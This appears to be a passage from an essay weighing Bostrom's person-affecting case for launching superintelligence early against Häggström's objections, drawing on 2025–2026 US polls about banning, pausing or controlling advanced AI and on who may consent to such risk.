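Many people would give up years of their own life for their children, but Bostrom thinks this makes little difference overall. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and these wishes might roughly cancel out.

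In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. He is particularly dismayed because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the case for caring about the far future. Häggström also thinks the paper gives too little weight to what people actually want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000.

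Suppose someone values humanity's survival after their own death as much as V extra years of their own life, and humanity would survive without the gamble. The gamble is then worth taking if (1 − x) × (1,400 + V) > 40 + V, so x must be below 1,360 / (1,400 + V). That limit is 91% if V is 100, 49% if V is 1,400, and 9% if V is 14,000. Mild concern for posterity therefore changes little, but strong concern reverses the conclusion at most of the risk levels in the timing table.

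Person-affecting reasoning also looks less attractive when applied to the past. If an earlier generation had seen a small chance of living for 1,400 years, the same calculation could have justified staking the whole human future on it, including all of us.

Bostrom has replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct or complete. He thinks it may be part of a sensible ethical outlook, and that it is useful to work out what it implies. He also points out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. But preferring present people is very different from not caring whether anyone comes after them.

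Häggström calls the paper's disclaimer a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless policy as merely the result of a calculation. This is a little unfair, since Bostrom says plainly that the paper does not by itself support any policy. But he then offers as its practical upshot a slogan that is much easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

### What the public says it wants

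In a late September survey of 1,000 registered US voters, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The survey, by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

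Support for a ban depends heavily on the question. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a September poll of more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 68% to 25%. In June, the AI Policy Institute had asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results:

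| Choice offered | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |

People seem to want AI controlled more than banned. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll of adults nationwide, found that 47% wanted companies to slow down development of powerful AI, while 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety. A poll that month in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

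The public also takes the medical benefits seriously. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, who first read a description of "superhuman AI" and were told that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. In the survey, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to. Overall, 64% said that developers should never build it or should build it only after confirming that it was safe and controllable, including 30% who said never.

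Curing diseases was more popular than ending death. In the survey, 83% of respondents called cures a good reason to build AI that only matched human experts. Many people may want the cures without the rest of the gamble, which is reasonable if expert-level AI can deliver them.

Older and poorer people, who gain most from an early launch in Bostrom's model, seem more wary of AI than others. According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. In the Bryson Gillette survey, an immediate pause until AI was proven safe was the second most popular approach among households earning under $50,000 a year, but wasn't in the top three among richer households. Bostrom anticipates such a mismatch. Older people may think the risk is higher or the benefits less likely, and they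 may be thinking of their grandchildren. They may also be wrong about their own interests, but anyone who acts on that assumption overrules the people they say they want to help.

None of these polls asked how much risk of death people would accept for a much longer life, so they can't confirm or refute Häggström's guess. They also sampled only Americans, while the risk would fall on everyone.

### Who may accept the risk for others?

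Surgery normally requires the patient's consent, and Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the odds, and that his analysis could inform whoever decides about AI. His reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who should decide.

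Refusing to build superintelligence also imposes a risk on people who didn't choose it. A woman dying of cancer might gladly accept a 50% chance of death for a chance of a cure, and a ban would take that chance away. She can't take the gamble alone, so either choice overrides somebody's wishes. If humanity waits, she would lose her chance, but those who survive could still decide to launch later, whereas nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone.

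A majority vote wouldn't fully settle the matter, because a majority can agree to a risk that falls mostly on the minority. Democracies routinely impose risks on unwilling people, for example by allowing traffic and air pollution, but they don't usually accept a serious chance of killing the whole population.

The American polls suggest that most people would agree to superintelligence only once its developers have shown they can control it. Nobody can show that yet, so company leaders who go ahead now are accepting the risk on behalf of people who have mostly told pollsters to wait. A gravely ill executive could reasonably accept a 50% risk for himself, but he has no right to accept it for a healthy child in another country who has 60 years ahead of her and may never get the treatment.
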